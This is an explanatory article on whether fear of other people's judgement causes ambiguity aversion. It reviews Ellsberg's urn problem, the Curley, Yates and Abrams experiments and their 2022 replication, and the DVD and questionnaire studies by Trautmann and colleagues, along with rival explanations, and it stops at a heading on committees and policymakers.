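# Fear of negative evaluation as a source of ambiguity aversion

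## What is ambiguity aversion, and how could fear of other people's judgement cause it?

Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to prefer a bet with known odds, such as one on a fair die, to a bet with unknown odds, even when the chooser has no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Decision theorists call the first bet risky and the second ambiguous, although in everyday speech "risky" often describes the bet with unknown odds. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, from uncertainty that cannot be measured.

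*Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008) cites earlier findings that many people give up significant sums to avoid an ambiguous option, meaning one with unknown odds, and that business owners and managers who are used to uncertain decisions show the same preference. One explanation is that people expect others to judge them, and a loss at unknown odds is harder to defend than a loss at known odds.

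### Ellsberg's two-colour bet

The standard demonstration of ambiguity aversion is a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg wanted to describe situations in which reasonable people deliberately depart from the leading theory of rational choice, best known in the form the statistician Leonard Savage gave it in 1954. Anyone who obeys Savage's axioms acts as if they attached a numerical probability to every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by those probabilities. These subjective probabilities are the chooser's own degrees of belief, which an observer can work out from the chooser's bets.

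Ellsberg asked the reader to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, which the player can confirm. The other holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio unknown to the player, so anywhere from 0 to 100 could be red. The player bets on a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour is right and nothing if it is wrong. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But most prefer to draw from the known urn, both when they must bet on red and when they must bet on black. A small minority prefers the unknown urn both times, and some people are indifferent throughout. Ellsberg admitted that these reports came from "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) points out that many later experiments confirmed the majority pattern.

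No subjective probability is consistent with preferring the known urn for both colours. If p is the player's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, the probability of black is 1 − p, because every ball is red or black. Both urns offer the same prize for a win and nothing for a loss, so the player should choose the urn with the better chance of winning. Preferring the known urn for red means that 0.5 > p, but preferring it for black means that 0.5 > 1 − p, so p would have to be both below and above 0.5. If p is exactly 0.5, the player should be indifferent between the urns, and any other value makes the unknown urn the better bet for one of the colours. Neither the size of the prize nor ordinary caution about risk can explain the preference, because there are only two outcomes and the choice of urn affects only the chance of winning.

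The unknown urn could just as well hold 90 red balls as 90 black ones. For a single draw, the chance of red depends only on the average share of red balls across the 101 possible mixtures, weighted by how likely the player thinks each mixture is. If every number of red balls from 0 to 100 seems equally likely, that chance is one half.

Another reply is that somebody may have rigged the urn. Against Ellsberg's original questions this has some force, since the questioner names the colour, and a player who has to bet on red can suspect a shortage of red. Ellsberg saw the point. In a footnote he observed that his version never let the player choose both colour and urn freely, as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had done in some experiments with students, and that a player with that freedom could flip a coin to pick the colour. Suppose the urn holds k red balls. A player who bets on red after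 heads and on black after tails wins with probability

½ × k/100 + ½ × (100 − k)/100 = ½,

whatever k is. A cheat who fills the urn entirely with black balls gains nothing, so long as the cheat cannot swap the balls after hearing the colour. Put more simply, as Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, do, the unknown urn cannot be short of both colours at once. Of course, a player may fail to notice this protection and stay suspicious anyway.

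### From a lost bet to blame

If a player thinks the two urns are equally likely to pay out but still prefers the one with known odds, something other than the chance of winning must explain the choice. According to the social explanation, the player chooses the known odds because of what other people will think after a loss.

Trautmann and colleagues reason roughly as follows. Someone who sees the player lose looks for the cause. If the player drew from the known urn, there was nothing more to learn about the odds, so the observer attributes the loss to bad luck. If the player drew from the unknown urn, they bet without knowing the mix of colours, which was relevant to the odds. The observer can then blame the loss on an uninformed choice or a lack of skill. The player foresees this and chooses the known urn because that choice will be easier to defend.

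The blame may be unfair, since by the argument above the unknown urn was no worse a bet. But Heath and Tversky point out that blame is tempting because a guess about the unknown urn may be wrong before anyone draws, if most of the balls turn out to be the other colour, whereas a guess about the known urn can go wrong only at the draw. Someone who empties the unknown urn afterwards and counts 70 black balls can tell a player who bet on red that it was a bad bet from the start. The player can truthfully reply that they had no way of knowing, but this still sounds like an excuse.

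For the mechanism to work, players must also have some idea of what observers will think, and Trautmann and colleagues cite evidence that they do. Keren and Gerritsen found in 1999 that a majority of people consider the risky option better, and Kocher and Trautmann found in 2007 that people correctly anticipate this attitude in others. Researchers have also studied accountability, the expectation of having to explain one's choice or its result. When people do not know what their audience thinks and have not already committed themselves, they tend to pick the option they can most easily justify over the one they would otherwise consider best.

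The idea that a loss on the ambiguous urn may embarrass the player is almost as old as the bet itself. Trautmann and colleagues credit it to the economist William Fellner, writing in 1961, and to the statistician Harry Roberts and Ellsberg himself, who argued over the bet in print in 1963. *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* (Curley, Yates and Abrams, 1986) named the hypothesis other-evaluation and tested it alongside five other explanations.

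The psychologists David Watson and Ronald Friend introduced the term "fear of negative evaluation", or FNE, in 1969. It meant apprehension about other people's judgements, distress at unfavourable ones, and the expectation of receiving them. They wrote a thirty-item questionnaire to measure it, which Mark Leary cut to twelve items in 1983. Trautmann and colleagues borrowed the term for the social effects at work in Ellsberg's bet, and its meaning widened to include situations as well as a trait. Watson and Friend measured how much FNE a person tends to have, but an experimenter can also create it by giving the player an audience, or try to remove it by taking the audience away.

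### Credit as well as blame

Heath and Tversky included blame in a broader account, the competence hypothesis, which holds that people prefer to bet in areas where they feel knowledgeable when the bets seem equally likely to win. They argue that this is mainly because a bet brings credit or blame as well as money. In a game of pure chance, people put both wins and losses down to luck. A football expert who bets on a match can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. For someone who knows little about football, a win looks like a lucky guess and a loss looks like ignorance. The balance of credit to blame is therefore best in a field one knows well, worst in a field one knows poorly, and somewhere in between for dice and lotteries. Heath and Tversky explain the dislike of the unknown urn in the same way, because the mix of colours is knowable in principle but the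 player does not know it.

They had some evidence that this matters apart from vague odds. They offered 184 people a choice between guessing whether a random stock would go up or down tomorrow and guessing whether it had gone up or down yesterday, without checking a newspaper. A correct guess won $5, though only one participant in ten actually played. The odds were equally unclear in both bets, but 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow's price. Nobody can know tomorrow's price yet, so not knowing it isn't a failing.

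In another experiment, 55 students answered general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They could then bet on their answer or on a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. They tended to bet on the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and on their own answer when it was higher. If people simply disliked vague odds, they should have chosen the lottery every time, because its odds came from a count of numbered chips in a bag, which is always less vague than confidence in an answer.

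Klein and colleagues objected that most tests of this kind fail to separate ambiguity from personal control, which people also like. They gave 47 students a hypothetical choice between a lottery with a 70% chance of winning and a quiz on pop culture, a subject on which students at the same university rated themselves above average. Chance would decide whether the quiz was hard, with about half of students passing, or easy, with about 90% passing. Thirty-three of the 47 chose the lottery. The experiment had no comparison group, but it suggests that feeling competent does not fully remove the dislike of unknown odds.

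Heath and Tversky's account is also broader than fear of negative evaluation, because it includes players who may be judged only by themselves, as well as those judged by others. For instance, their stock-market result is equally consistent with private embarrassment and fear of an audience.

### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation illustrates how much blame people must expect for the social explanation to work. The prizes come from a questionnaire that Trautmann and colleagues gave to students, but the values assigned to blame are made up.

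The known urn pays €15 and the unknown urn pays €16. The player picks the colour, treats both urns as an even chance, and values money in proportion to its amount. A loss on the known urn brings blame that the player would pay r euros to avoid, and a loss on the unknown urn brings blame worth a euros. Blame follows only a loss, which happens half the time, so the two bets are worth:

- known urn: ½ × 15 − ½ × r = 7.5 − r/2
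- unknown urn: ½ × 16 − ½ × a = 8 − a/2

The known urn is the better choice only if 7.5 − r/2 is greater than 8 − a/2, which happens when a exceeds r by more than €1.

| Blame after a loss on the known urn (r) | Blame after a loss on the unknown urn (a) | Value of known urn | Value of unknown urn | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €7.50 | €8.00 | unknown |
| €1 | €1.50 | €7.00 | €7.25 | unknown |
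| €1 | €3 | €7.00 | €6.50 | known |
| €5 | €5 | €5.00 | €5.50 | unknown |

The last row shows that the player should still take the extra euro, even under heavy blame, if observers are equally harsh about both losses. Only the difference between a and r can make the player give it up. An audience can widen that difference. Suppose each observer adds 20 cents to r and 60 cents to a. With two observers the gap is 80 cents and the player stays with the unknown urn, but with three it is €1.20 and the player switches. In the first row nobody can tell that the player lost, so a and r are both zero and the unknown urn is better by 50 cents.

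The social explanation also removes the contradiction in Ellsberg's bet. With equal prizes, a player who thinks red and black are equally likely in both urns will still prefer the known urn for either colour whenever a is greater than r. The earlier proof assumed that a loss is the same outcome whichever urn the player chose, but blame makes the outcomes different. On this explanation, the usual choice need not involve a mistake about probability.

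### Rival explanations

The same choice could have other causes. The player may suspect that someone has rigged the unknown urn, and may not see that a free choice of colour removes the danger. The player may expect to feel regret or self-reproach after losing on the unknown urn, in which case r and a in the illustration would stay above zero even if nobody else ever learned of the loss. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, attribute the preference to a comparison with a clearer bet or with better-informed people, which makes the player feel ignorant. Or people may just dislike unknown odds, as much in private as in public. This is close to how Ellsberg described it: people don't expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates. A player whose best guess for the chance of winning on the unknown urn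 is 50% might treat it as 45% whether betting on red or on black.

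## What did Curley, Yates and Abrams find in 1986, and does it replicate?

Curley and colleagues took five explanations of ambiguity aversion from earlier work and added a sixth, that people's avoidance of the ambiguous option is not deliberate. They tested all six in five experiments with bets for money. Only other-evaluation, the idea that people pick the option they expect to be easiest to justify to others, affected participants' choices. Trautmann and colleagues (2008) found further support for it, as did Yiu's (2022) University of Hong Kong master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*. However, neither study repeated the original procedure, in which people expected to play their bet in front of others, and Yiu's results also favour explanations that the 1986 experiments had counted against.

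### The explanations that failed

The experiments were variants of Ellsberg's two-colour bet that used bags instead of urns. Camerer and Weber (1992) summarised them in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, a review of research on ambiguity.

According to the hostile-nature hypothesis, people avoid the ambiguous bag because they suspect it is biased against them. Participants had to imagine filling the bag themselves and say whether they could bias the bet against the player whichever colour the player picked. Yiu and the psychologist Gilad Feldman quote these instructions in PCI Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter #175*, written when they were planning the replication. The right answer is no, as with Ellsberg's urn. Camerer and Weber report that participants who answered no were still ambiguity averse, so the preference does not depend on suspicion, though suspicion may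 well put some people off.

According to the forced-choice hypothesis, people who have no preference but must pick a bag may use the known odds as a tie-breaker, which would make them look ambiguity averse. The statistician Harry Roberts had suspected something similar. When Curley and colleagues allowed participants to say that they were indifferent, many still preferred the known odds. Camerer and Weber also describe a 1985 experiment in which Cohen, Jaffray and Said worked out how much each person thought two bets on 10 French francs were worth, and treated a gap of half a franc as indifference. By that measure, 59% of people were ambiguity averse, 35% were indifferent and 6% preferred the ambiguous bet. Tie-breaking could therefore inflate the number of people who seem ambiguity averse, but it cannot account for all of them.

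Curley and colleagues also found no correlation between attitudes to risk and attitudes to ambiguity, and neither did Cohen, Jaffray and Said. If ambiguity aversion were just ordinary caution about risk, the people who most dislike gambling at known odds should also be the keenest to avoid unknown odds. Camerer and Weber warn that the lack of correlation could be a result of poor measurement. If only half of the variation in each score reflects a lasting attitude and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2, which a small experiment could easily miss.

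The sixth proposal was that people avoid ambiguity by mistake, as they might slip in arithmetic. If so, they should change their minds once somebody explains the problem. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 49 students written arguments for ambiguity aversion and for the Savage axiom that rules it out. Most students found the case for ambiguity aversion more compelling, and 80% then made the choices that break the axiom. Curley and colleagues got much the same result with slightly different arguments. Camerer and Weber concede that the arguments for the axiom may have been poor, but point out that pushing harder might show participants which answer the experimenter wants.

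The remaining explanation is self-evaluation, the idea that people fear their own regret. Participants did not avoid the ambiguous bag more when they knew they would see its contents afterwards, which counts against the idea that they dread finding out that the other colour was the better bet. But a player may also feel foolish just for having lost on unknown odds, whether or not anyone opens the bag, and the result does not test that kind of regret.

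### Playing the bet in front of other people

According to Camerer and Weber, participants were significantly more ambiguity averse when they expected to play their chosen bet and have the bag's contents revealed in front of other participants.

Trautmann and colleagues later described this manipulation as having more people watch the decision, whereas Klein and colleagues wrote that other people would learn the contents of the ambiguous urn. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because the other participants would see both the bet and the contents. "More people" is fair because an experimenter can see the result anyway, so the other participants add to an audience of at least one. The phrase should not be taken to mean that larger and smaller crowds were compared, since Camerer and Weber don't mention such a comparison.

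Revealing the bag's contents had no effect without an audience, so the prospect of learning them cannot explain the increase by itself. It is less clear whether an audience would be enough if the contents stayed hidden. If people fear blame for a bet that was bad from the start, a closed bag should worry them less. Testing this would require a group that played in public with the contents hidden, and Camerer and Weber do not mention one.

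It is also hard to tell how many people would have picked a different bag because of the audience. Participants rated the strength of their preference on a seven-point scale, which can register small shifts that a simple choice would miss. But the average could have risen without anyone switching bags, if people who already preferred the known odds came to prefer them slightly more.

Camerer and Weber concluded that the effect of an audience was weak and should be replicated. They left it out of their table of established findings, which included only results that more than one study had obtained. Trautmann and colleagues are more favourable, writing that the audience increased ambiguity aversion more than anything else the 1986 experiments varied. This is true but not very informative, because the other changes made no detectable difference. The result could also be due to chance. If researchers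 run six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and none of the explanations is true, the chance that at least one test will succeed is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The 1986 tests were not all of this form, but one success among several failures needs to be replicated.

### Students who might have to explain their choice

Trautmann and colleagues tried a simpler version in a classroom. They gave 41 students a questionnaire with the choice described earlier, between €15 on the known urn and €16 on the unknown one. The extra euro deals with the tie-breaking problem, since a student who does not mind ambiguity should take it. Before choosing, 19 students had to write down their names and email addresses and read a warning that someone from the economics department might ask them to explain their choice. The other 22 gave no personal details. Of the students who might have to explain themselves,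 15 (79%) chose the known urn, compared with 11 (50%) of the anonymous students.

A gap of 29 percentage points is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-sided value is about 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Trautmann and colleagues state that their results do not change under Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, but that test gives a one-sided value of about 0.054 on these counts. With 41 students, the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to over 50 points.

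The social pressure also differed from that in 1986. The students might be interviewed about their reasons, but no crowd would watch them win or lose. The bets were hypothetical and no one drew a ball, so nobody could lose. If fear of blame affected the students' choices, they must have worried about defending the choice itself or imagined how a loss would look. Trautmann and colleagues think imagining a loss is enough, and cite evidence that people can feel embarrassed by social encounters they only imagine. These two very different kinds of social pressure moved people in the same direction, which is somewhat encouraging.

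The same argument could explain why half of the anonymous students gave up the extra euro, since they too may have imagined someone watching. But a private dislike of unknown odds would explain it just as well. Trautmann and colleagues therefore designed their main experiment so that nobody else could tell whether a player had lost.

### The replication of 2022

Yiu had a much larger sample of 804 Americans, after exclusions, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The study began as a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. The editor, Chris Chambers, accepted the plan in principle in June 2022 in *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance*, published by PCI Registered Reports. Acceptance at this stage guards against choosing the analysis to suit the results, but it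 does not cover the results themselves. No second-stage acceptance or journal article appears to have followed, so the thesis appears to be the only source for the findings.

The study closely replicated only the first of the 1986 experiments. That replication found a weak overall preference for the known odds (Cramér's V = 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1) and a correlation between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. Yiu used looser versions of the second and fourth experiments to test hostility, regret and other-evaluation.

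| Explanation | Result in 1986 | Yiu's result, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General uncertainty avoidance | No correlation between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion | r = 0.38 (0.26 to 0.46) |
| Hostile nature | People who thought bias impossible were still ambiguity averse | h = 2.66 (2.43 to 2.90) |
| Self-evaluation (regret) | Revealing the contents afterwards had no effect | d = 1.43 (1.09 to 1.77) |
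| Other-evaluation | Stronger preference for known odds in front of others | d = 1.41 (1.07 to 1.74) |

The figure for other-evaluation is large, but it probably reflects a difference in ratings rather than choices. The statistic d is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Yiu and Feldman told PCI Registered Reports that each participant would be in one of four conditions, make a single choice, and rate how justifiable to others a choice was, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("highly"). Ratings given online can show that people think known odds are easier to justify, but not that an audience would change their bets.

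The width of the interval suggests which groups were compared. With 804 people in four conditions, each condition would have about 200, and comparing two whole conditions would give an interval of roughly 1.19 to 1.63. The reported interval is about 1.5 times as wide, which would fit a comparison within one condition, for instance between 140 people who chose one bag and 60 who chose the other. If so, the figure may show only that people who picked the known odds found their choice easier to defend than people who picked the unknown odds did. They could have thought so before choosing, or only when they answered the questionnaire.

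The hostility result, h = 2.66, is even odder. The statistic h compares two percentages and has a maximum of 3.14, reached when one is 100% and the other is 0%. If it compared how many people chose the known odds in the hostility and ordinary conditions, a value of 2.66 would mean that at most about 6% chose them in the ordinary condition, even if everyone did in the hostility condition. That would contradict the general preference for known odds that Yiu found. The figure more likely describes what participants believed about the bag, or how answers divided within the hostility condition alone.

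The draft instructions for that condition told participants that the mix in the ambiguous bag was "likely to be distributed in a biased manner against you". In PCI Registered Reports' *Stage 1 Review for Revisiting the psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, the reviewer Hayley Jach objected that this gives people information about the odds, which makes the bag less ambiguous and the other bag the sensible choice. Yiu and Feldman replied that the sentence conveys nothing about the actual odds, and they added questions about how ambiguous each bag seemed.

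Jach's objection is the stronger one. A player who believes the warning might put the chance of winning at 40%, say, and would then do better with the 50% bag on any theory of rational choice. Preferring the known bag in this condition would therefore not be ambiguity aversion. It also wouldn't conflict with the 1986 finding, because a warning about bias can put people off a bag even if most people who avoid ambiguous bags don't suspect bias.

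The correlation of 0.38 is harder to dismiss because it comes from the close replication. Differences in risk aversion account for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences in ambiguity aversion, but the correlation suggests that the general dislike of uncertainty Curley and colleagues looked for may exist, and that they missed it for the reason Camerer and Weber gave.

The results for regret and other-evaluation are almost identical, so the thesis doesn't support one explanation over the other. This is not very surprising if both come from ratings, since people who would find a bet hard to defend to others probably also expect to regret it. Curley and colleagues could separate the two because they changed who would see inside the bag, and a direct replication would have to do the same.

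## Does ambiguity aversion disappear when nobody can judge the result?

Ambiguity aversion disappeared in the main experiment of Trautmann and colleagues, where players kept secret which of two prizes they wanted, so nobody else could tell whether they had won. This result supports the social explanation better than the audience effect reported in 1986 does. But secrecy also removed other possible reasons for avoiding the unknown odds, so the result is weaker evidence for their further suggestion that fear of judgement may be necessary for ambiguity aversion.

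### A prize that only the player can rank

The participants were 140 students in Amsterdam and Rotterdam, mostly studying economics or business, who took part one at a time. Every player won a DVD worth €7, either *About a Boy* or *Catch Me If You Can*. Trautmann and colleagues chose these films after surveying 50 other students, 70% of whom had a strong preference between them. Neither film was more respectable to like, and men and women had similar tastes, so an observer would struggle to guess which one a player wanted.

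The game had four steps:

1. The player decided which film they wanted. Half of the players wrote it down in front of the experimenter, and the other half had instructions to keep it to themselves.
2. The player put a sticker with a cross on one DVD and a sticker with a circle on the other, whichever way round they liked.
3. The player drew a card from one of two stacks. Each card listed the numbers 1 to 6 with a cross or a circle beside each number. Every card in the known stack had three crosses and three circles, while a card in the ambiguous stack could have any number of crosses from zero to six.
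4. The player rolled a die, found the number on the card, and took the DVD with the matching sticker.

Suppose a player who wanted *About a Boy* gets *Catch Me If You Can*. If they wrote down their preference, the experimenter knows they lost and may wonder why they drew from the ambiguous stack. If they kept it secret, the experimenter sees the same card, roll and DVD but cannot tell whether the player lost.

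For 80 players, the two stacks cost the same. The other 60 received €10, had to buy a card, and kept the change. A card cost €9.70 from the known stack and €9.20 from the ambiguous one. The table shows the share of players who chose the known stack.

| | Same price | Ambiguous card 50 cents cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter knows the preference | 65% of 40 | 43% of 30 |
| Preference is secret | 33% of 40 | 17% of 30 |

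Secrecy lowered the share by roughly 30 percentage points at either price. The groups were small, so the true effect at equal prices could be anywhere from about 12 to 53 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. The 65% is also fairly typical. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveyed 40 experiments and found that on average about 57% of participants were ambiguity averse, with a range of 8% to 93%.

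If the players with a secret preference had been indifferent between the stacks, about half should have chosen each. Only 13 of 40 chose the known odds, which is significantly below half (two-sided p of about 0.04), so as a group they preferred ambiguity. Trautmann and colleagues suggest that players without an audience have no strong reason to choose either stack, and may follow their curiosity about the ambiguous card or their enjoyment of gambling. This is plausible, but it makes it harder to say that ambiguity aversion vanished, because these players could still have a private dislike of unknown odds that their curiosity outweighs.

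The discount gives a clearer test, for the same reason as the extra euro in the classroom questionnaire. Thirteen of 30 players paid 50 cents extra for the known odds when the experimenter knew which film they wanted, but only five of 30 did when their preference was secret. On average, players valued getting their preferred film rather than the other one at €2.19, so 50 cents was worth about 23 percentage points of the chance of getting it (0.50/2.19). Someone with average tastes who paid extra, and cared only about films and money, must have put the chance of winning with an ambiguous card below about 27%. Alternatively, they may have expected a loss on the ambiguous card to bring extra blame that was as bad as losing at least €1.

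### What players reported afterwards

After the game, the experimenters asked players in the secret groups which film they had wanted. Of the 40 who had a preference and had drawn an ambiguous card, 26 said they had won the film they wanted, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Trautmann and colleagues infer that some losers misreported their preference because losing on unknown odds was embarrassing. Among those who had drawn from the known stack, 8 of 14 said they had won, which is not significantly more than half.

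This evidence is weak. The two shares, 65% and 57%, barely differ, and a group of 14 is too small to show much either way. The ambiguous group's excess of six has a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. Players may also have persuaded themselves that they had wanted the film they got, which people can do without an audience.

Players were also asked whether the experimenter could have guessed their preference. Five of the 17 who had chosen the known odds thought so, compared with four of the 51 who had chosen the ambiguous card. This fits the social explanation, since players who felt exposed would have more reason to avoid the ambiguous stack. But the other 12 chose the known odds even though they thought the experimenter could not have guessed, so fear of the experimenter's judgement is a poor explanation for their choice. Some of them may have been indifferent and picked a stack at random.

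### Do people who fear judgement avoid ambiguity more?

If the social explanation is right, people who worry more about what others think should also be more ambiguity averse. In a third experiment, Trautmann and colleagues gave 63 people Leary's twelve-item questionnaire (scored from 12 to 60) and then an Ellsberg bet with a real prize of €15. The participants came in groups of four to six and knew that the experimenter would read out their choices and have them play in front of the group. They also stated the most they would pay for each bet, though they did not have to pay it.

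| | Average score | Extra they would pay for the known odds | Chose the known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring half (31 people) | 29 | €1.28 | 68% |
| Higher-scoring half (32 people) | 42 | €2.91 | 78% |

The difference in stated prices is statistically significant and large for bets that pay €7.50 on average. The difference in choices is not significant, and choices matter more here because real money depended on them.

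About two-thirds of the low scorers still chose the known odds. Trautmann and colleagues reply that people who score 29 are far from immune to others' opinions, and that these participants also risked losing in front of a group. In their regression, each additional point on the scale added 7.3 cents to the extra price. Extrapolating from the average score of about 36 to the minimum of 12 would leave an extra price of only about 40 cents, but this is a guess, because the experiment observed hardly anyone with a score near 12.

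A bigger problem is that every participant had an audience. People who score high on the questionnaire may be anxious in general and dislike unknown odds in private too. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure fear of negative evaluation, vary whether participants have an audience, and test whether the audience affects high scorers more than low scorers.

Muthukrishnan and colleagues did vary the audience in a 2009 experiment. According to *Collective choices under ambiguity* (2017), participants made more ambiguity-averse choices when they expected to learn the true odds in front of others than in private. Since they would learn the odds either way, the difference must come from the presence of other people.

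### What else secrecy might have changed

Perhaps writing down a film made players care more about getting it, while those who kept quiet stayed closer to indifferent and so had less at stake. Trautmann and colleagues reply that both groups put similar values on swapping the worse film for the better one. They add that a discount should have influenced players more if they cared less about the films, but it did not. The first reply is stronger, because the estimate behind the second is too imprecise (a standard error of 18 percentage points) to rule out a sizeable difference.

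Private regret cannot explain the drop either. Players whose preference was secret still knew whether they had lost, so any self-reproach should have been the same in both groups. This is a good argument about the difference between the groups, but it doesn't rule out some regret in both, which curiosity could have outweighed in the secret group.

Their reply about rigging is less convincing. They point out that the player assigned the stickers and rolled the die, and that the experimenter had nothing to gain because every player won a DVD. This was true whether or not the preference was secret. But an experimenter would have to know which film a player wanted in order to cheat them. Players who wrote down their preference could therefore be suspicious if they didn't see that the stickers protected them, whereas even a suspicious player could see that a secret preference is hard to rig against.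 Players also did not know that the DVDs cost the same. Secrecy may therefore have reduced suspicion as well as embarrassment. Suspicion is probably not the whole explanation, since people in the 1986 experiments avoided the ambiguous bag even when they understood that nobody could bias it against them.

Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, objects that the instructions stressed secrecy, which may have strengthened players' sense of facing an opponent who knew more than they did. But that should have made players avoid the ambiguous stack more, and they avoided it less. The objection is stronger if secrecy weakened that sense instead, because an experimenter who doesn't know a player's preference can't use knowledge of the cards against them.

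### Removing the person who knows the odds

Chen thinks people avoid the ambiguous urn because someone else, usually the experimenter, knows or may know what is in it. Economists call this asymmetric information, and in ordinary life it is a good reason for caution. The seller of a used car, for example, knows more about its faults than the buyer. People may carry this caution into Ellsberg's bet, where it does not help them.

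To remove the informed party, Chen had participants create the unknown odds themselves. In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 participants each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley. Each participant's "symbol coin" landed on whichever symbol most of the others had picked. Participants put a value on four bets, two on the symbol coin and two on an ordinary coin, and received the one they valued most. Nobody knew the odds on the symbol coin, but Chen reports that participants favoured these ambiguous bets in 14 of the 16 sessions. The symbol bets made up about 78% of first choices when the charts in the appendix to *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* are added together.

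In a second experiment, 146 people chose one of four such bets for a prize of €4. This time the computer drew a single ball from an urn filled with the symbols the other participants had picked. In the five sessions, 63%, 57%, 63%, 68% and 50% of participants chose an ambiguous bet, or 60% overall.

This apparent reversal of ambiguity aversion may have arisen because players thought the ambiguous bets were more likely to win. Someone who likes hearts may reasonably expect other people to like them too, and players in the first experiment did tend to bet on the symbol they had picked. If each of 25 other people has a 60% chance of picking the heart, the heart wins the majority about 85% of the time, which is much better than a coin toss. In the second experiment, the same taste for hearts would make the chance of winning only about 60%, and the ambiguous bets were less popular there. Chen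 accepts that these apparently better odds may have outweighed a little ambiguity aversion.

Chen also reports no comparison group that bet on an urn filled by the experimenter. Players in the first experiment were promised in the instructions that their bets would be anonymous, so fear of judgement may have been low as well.

Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, compared two ways of filling an ambiguous urn in a study of 233 students at two Dutch universities. In one group, the experimenter filled the urn. In another, a randomly chosen participant filled it in private and left before the others received their instructions, so nobody still involved knew the mix. Players picked their own winning colour and chose repeatedly between the ambiguous urn and urns with various known odds, which showed what known chance of winning they considered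 as good as the unknown one. With two colours, that chance averaged about 46% when the experimenter had filled the urn and 48% when a participant had. An overall index of ambiguity aversion, on which zero means neutral, was 0.102 with the experimenter and 0.114 with the participant, and the difference was not significant. If people mainly feared a better-informed experimenter, the index should have been lower when a participant filled the urn.

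The evidence is mixed. Chen cites a 2020 experiment by Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker in which fellow participants filled the urn and subjects showed no ambiguity aversion.

Oechssler and Roomets produced odds that nobody knew. Students hammered nails into a board without knowing its purpose, and the experimenters made it the back of a Galton box, a device in which balls bounce off pins as they fall. An urn would hold 30 marbles, 9 green and 21 blue or yellow. After everyone had bet, bouncy balls dropped through the box would determine how many were blue. Each student chose to bet on green or on one of the other colours, for €6. Green had a 30% chance of winning, while someone with no reason to favour blue or yellow should give each of them 35%.

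Of the 121 students, 45% bet on green despite its worse odds, compared with 38% of a comparison group of 53 who knew only that the mix of blue and yellow was unknown. Removing the informed party therefore did not reduce ambiguity aversion, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. Some of these bets may have been random, though. When 11 of the marbles were green, which gave green the better odds, 24% of students still bet on the ambiguous colour, and most of them said they had chosen by intuition or at random. Chen objects that the instructions described the aim as making the bag unpredictable, which might have put students off, but the comparison group chose green about as often without reading that description.

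People trained in probability also seem averse to unknown odds. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023) tested 84 actuaries at a professional congress and 125 university students. Each participant chose the winning colour. Both groups valued a bet on a deck with an unknown mix of colours about 19% less than a bet on a deck with equal numbers of each. The actuaries also bet on a deck that was either all red or all black. They valued this bet about as highly as an ordinary even chance when they knew that the two decks were equally likely, but about 12% less when they did not know how likely each was. The bets were equally simple, so the missing probability must account for the difference.

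### Is an audience necessary?

The experiments in which ambiguity aversion persisted are evidence against Chen's explanation, but they do not refute the social explanation, because the experimenters could still find out who had lost.

| Experiment | Removes the audience? | Removes the chance of rigging? | Removes the better-informed party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trautmann and colleagues, secret preference | Yes, unless someone guesses the film | Yes | No, but makes their knowledge useless |
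| Chen, symbols picked by participants | Partly, through anonymous bets | Yes, unless participants conspire | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, urn filled by a participant | No | Largely | Yes, once that participant leaves |
| Oechssler and Roomets, Galton box | No | Yes | Yes |

Fox and Tversky's comparative ignorance hypothesis is a more serious challenge. It holds that people avoid ambiguity when a clearer option makes them feel ignorant. In one of their studies, people who priced two hypothetical bets side by side offered about $24 for the one with known odds and $15 for the ambiguous one. People who priced only one bet offered about $18, whichever bet it was. The researchers could see everyone's answers, so being observed was not enough to produce ambiguity aversion.

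In the DVD experiment, too, being able to compare the options was not enough to produce ambiguity aversion. Players who kept their film preference secret saw both stacks, as the others did, and most chose the ambiguous one. Both results make sense if people fear blame for passing up a clearer option, since someone who never had that option has nothing to explain. A version of the experiment in which each player prices a card from only one stack would test this. If blame depends on having passed up the known odds, revealing the preferred film should then make little difference to what players offer for an ambiguous card.

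## Does the explanation carry over to institutions, including those deciding about AI?

In most of the experiments, people bet alone and for themselves. Officials and managers decide in committees and on behalf of other people, and they may have to answer for the result years later. Several experiments come closer to that situation, but most did not vary accountability, so they show whether institutions are likely to avoid unknown odds but not why. None of them involved a decision about AI, so applying the social explanation to AI policy is an inference.

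### Committees, agents and policymakers

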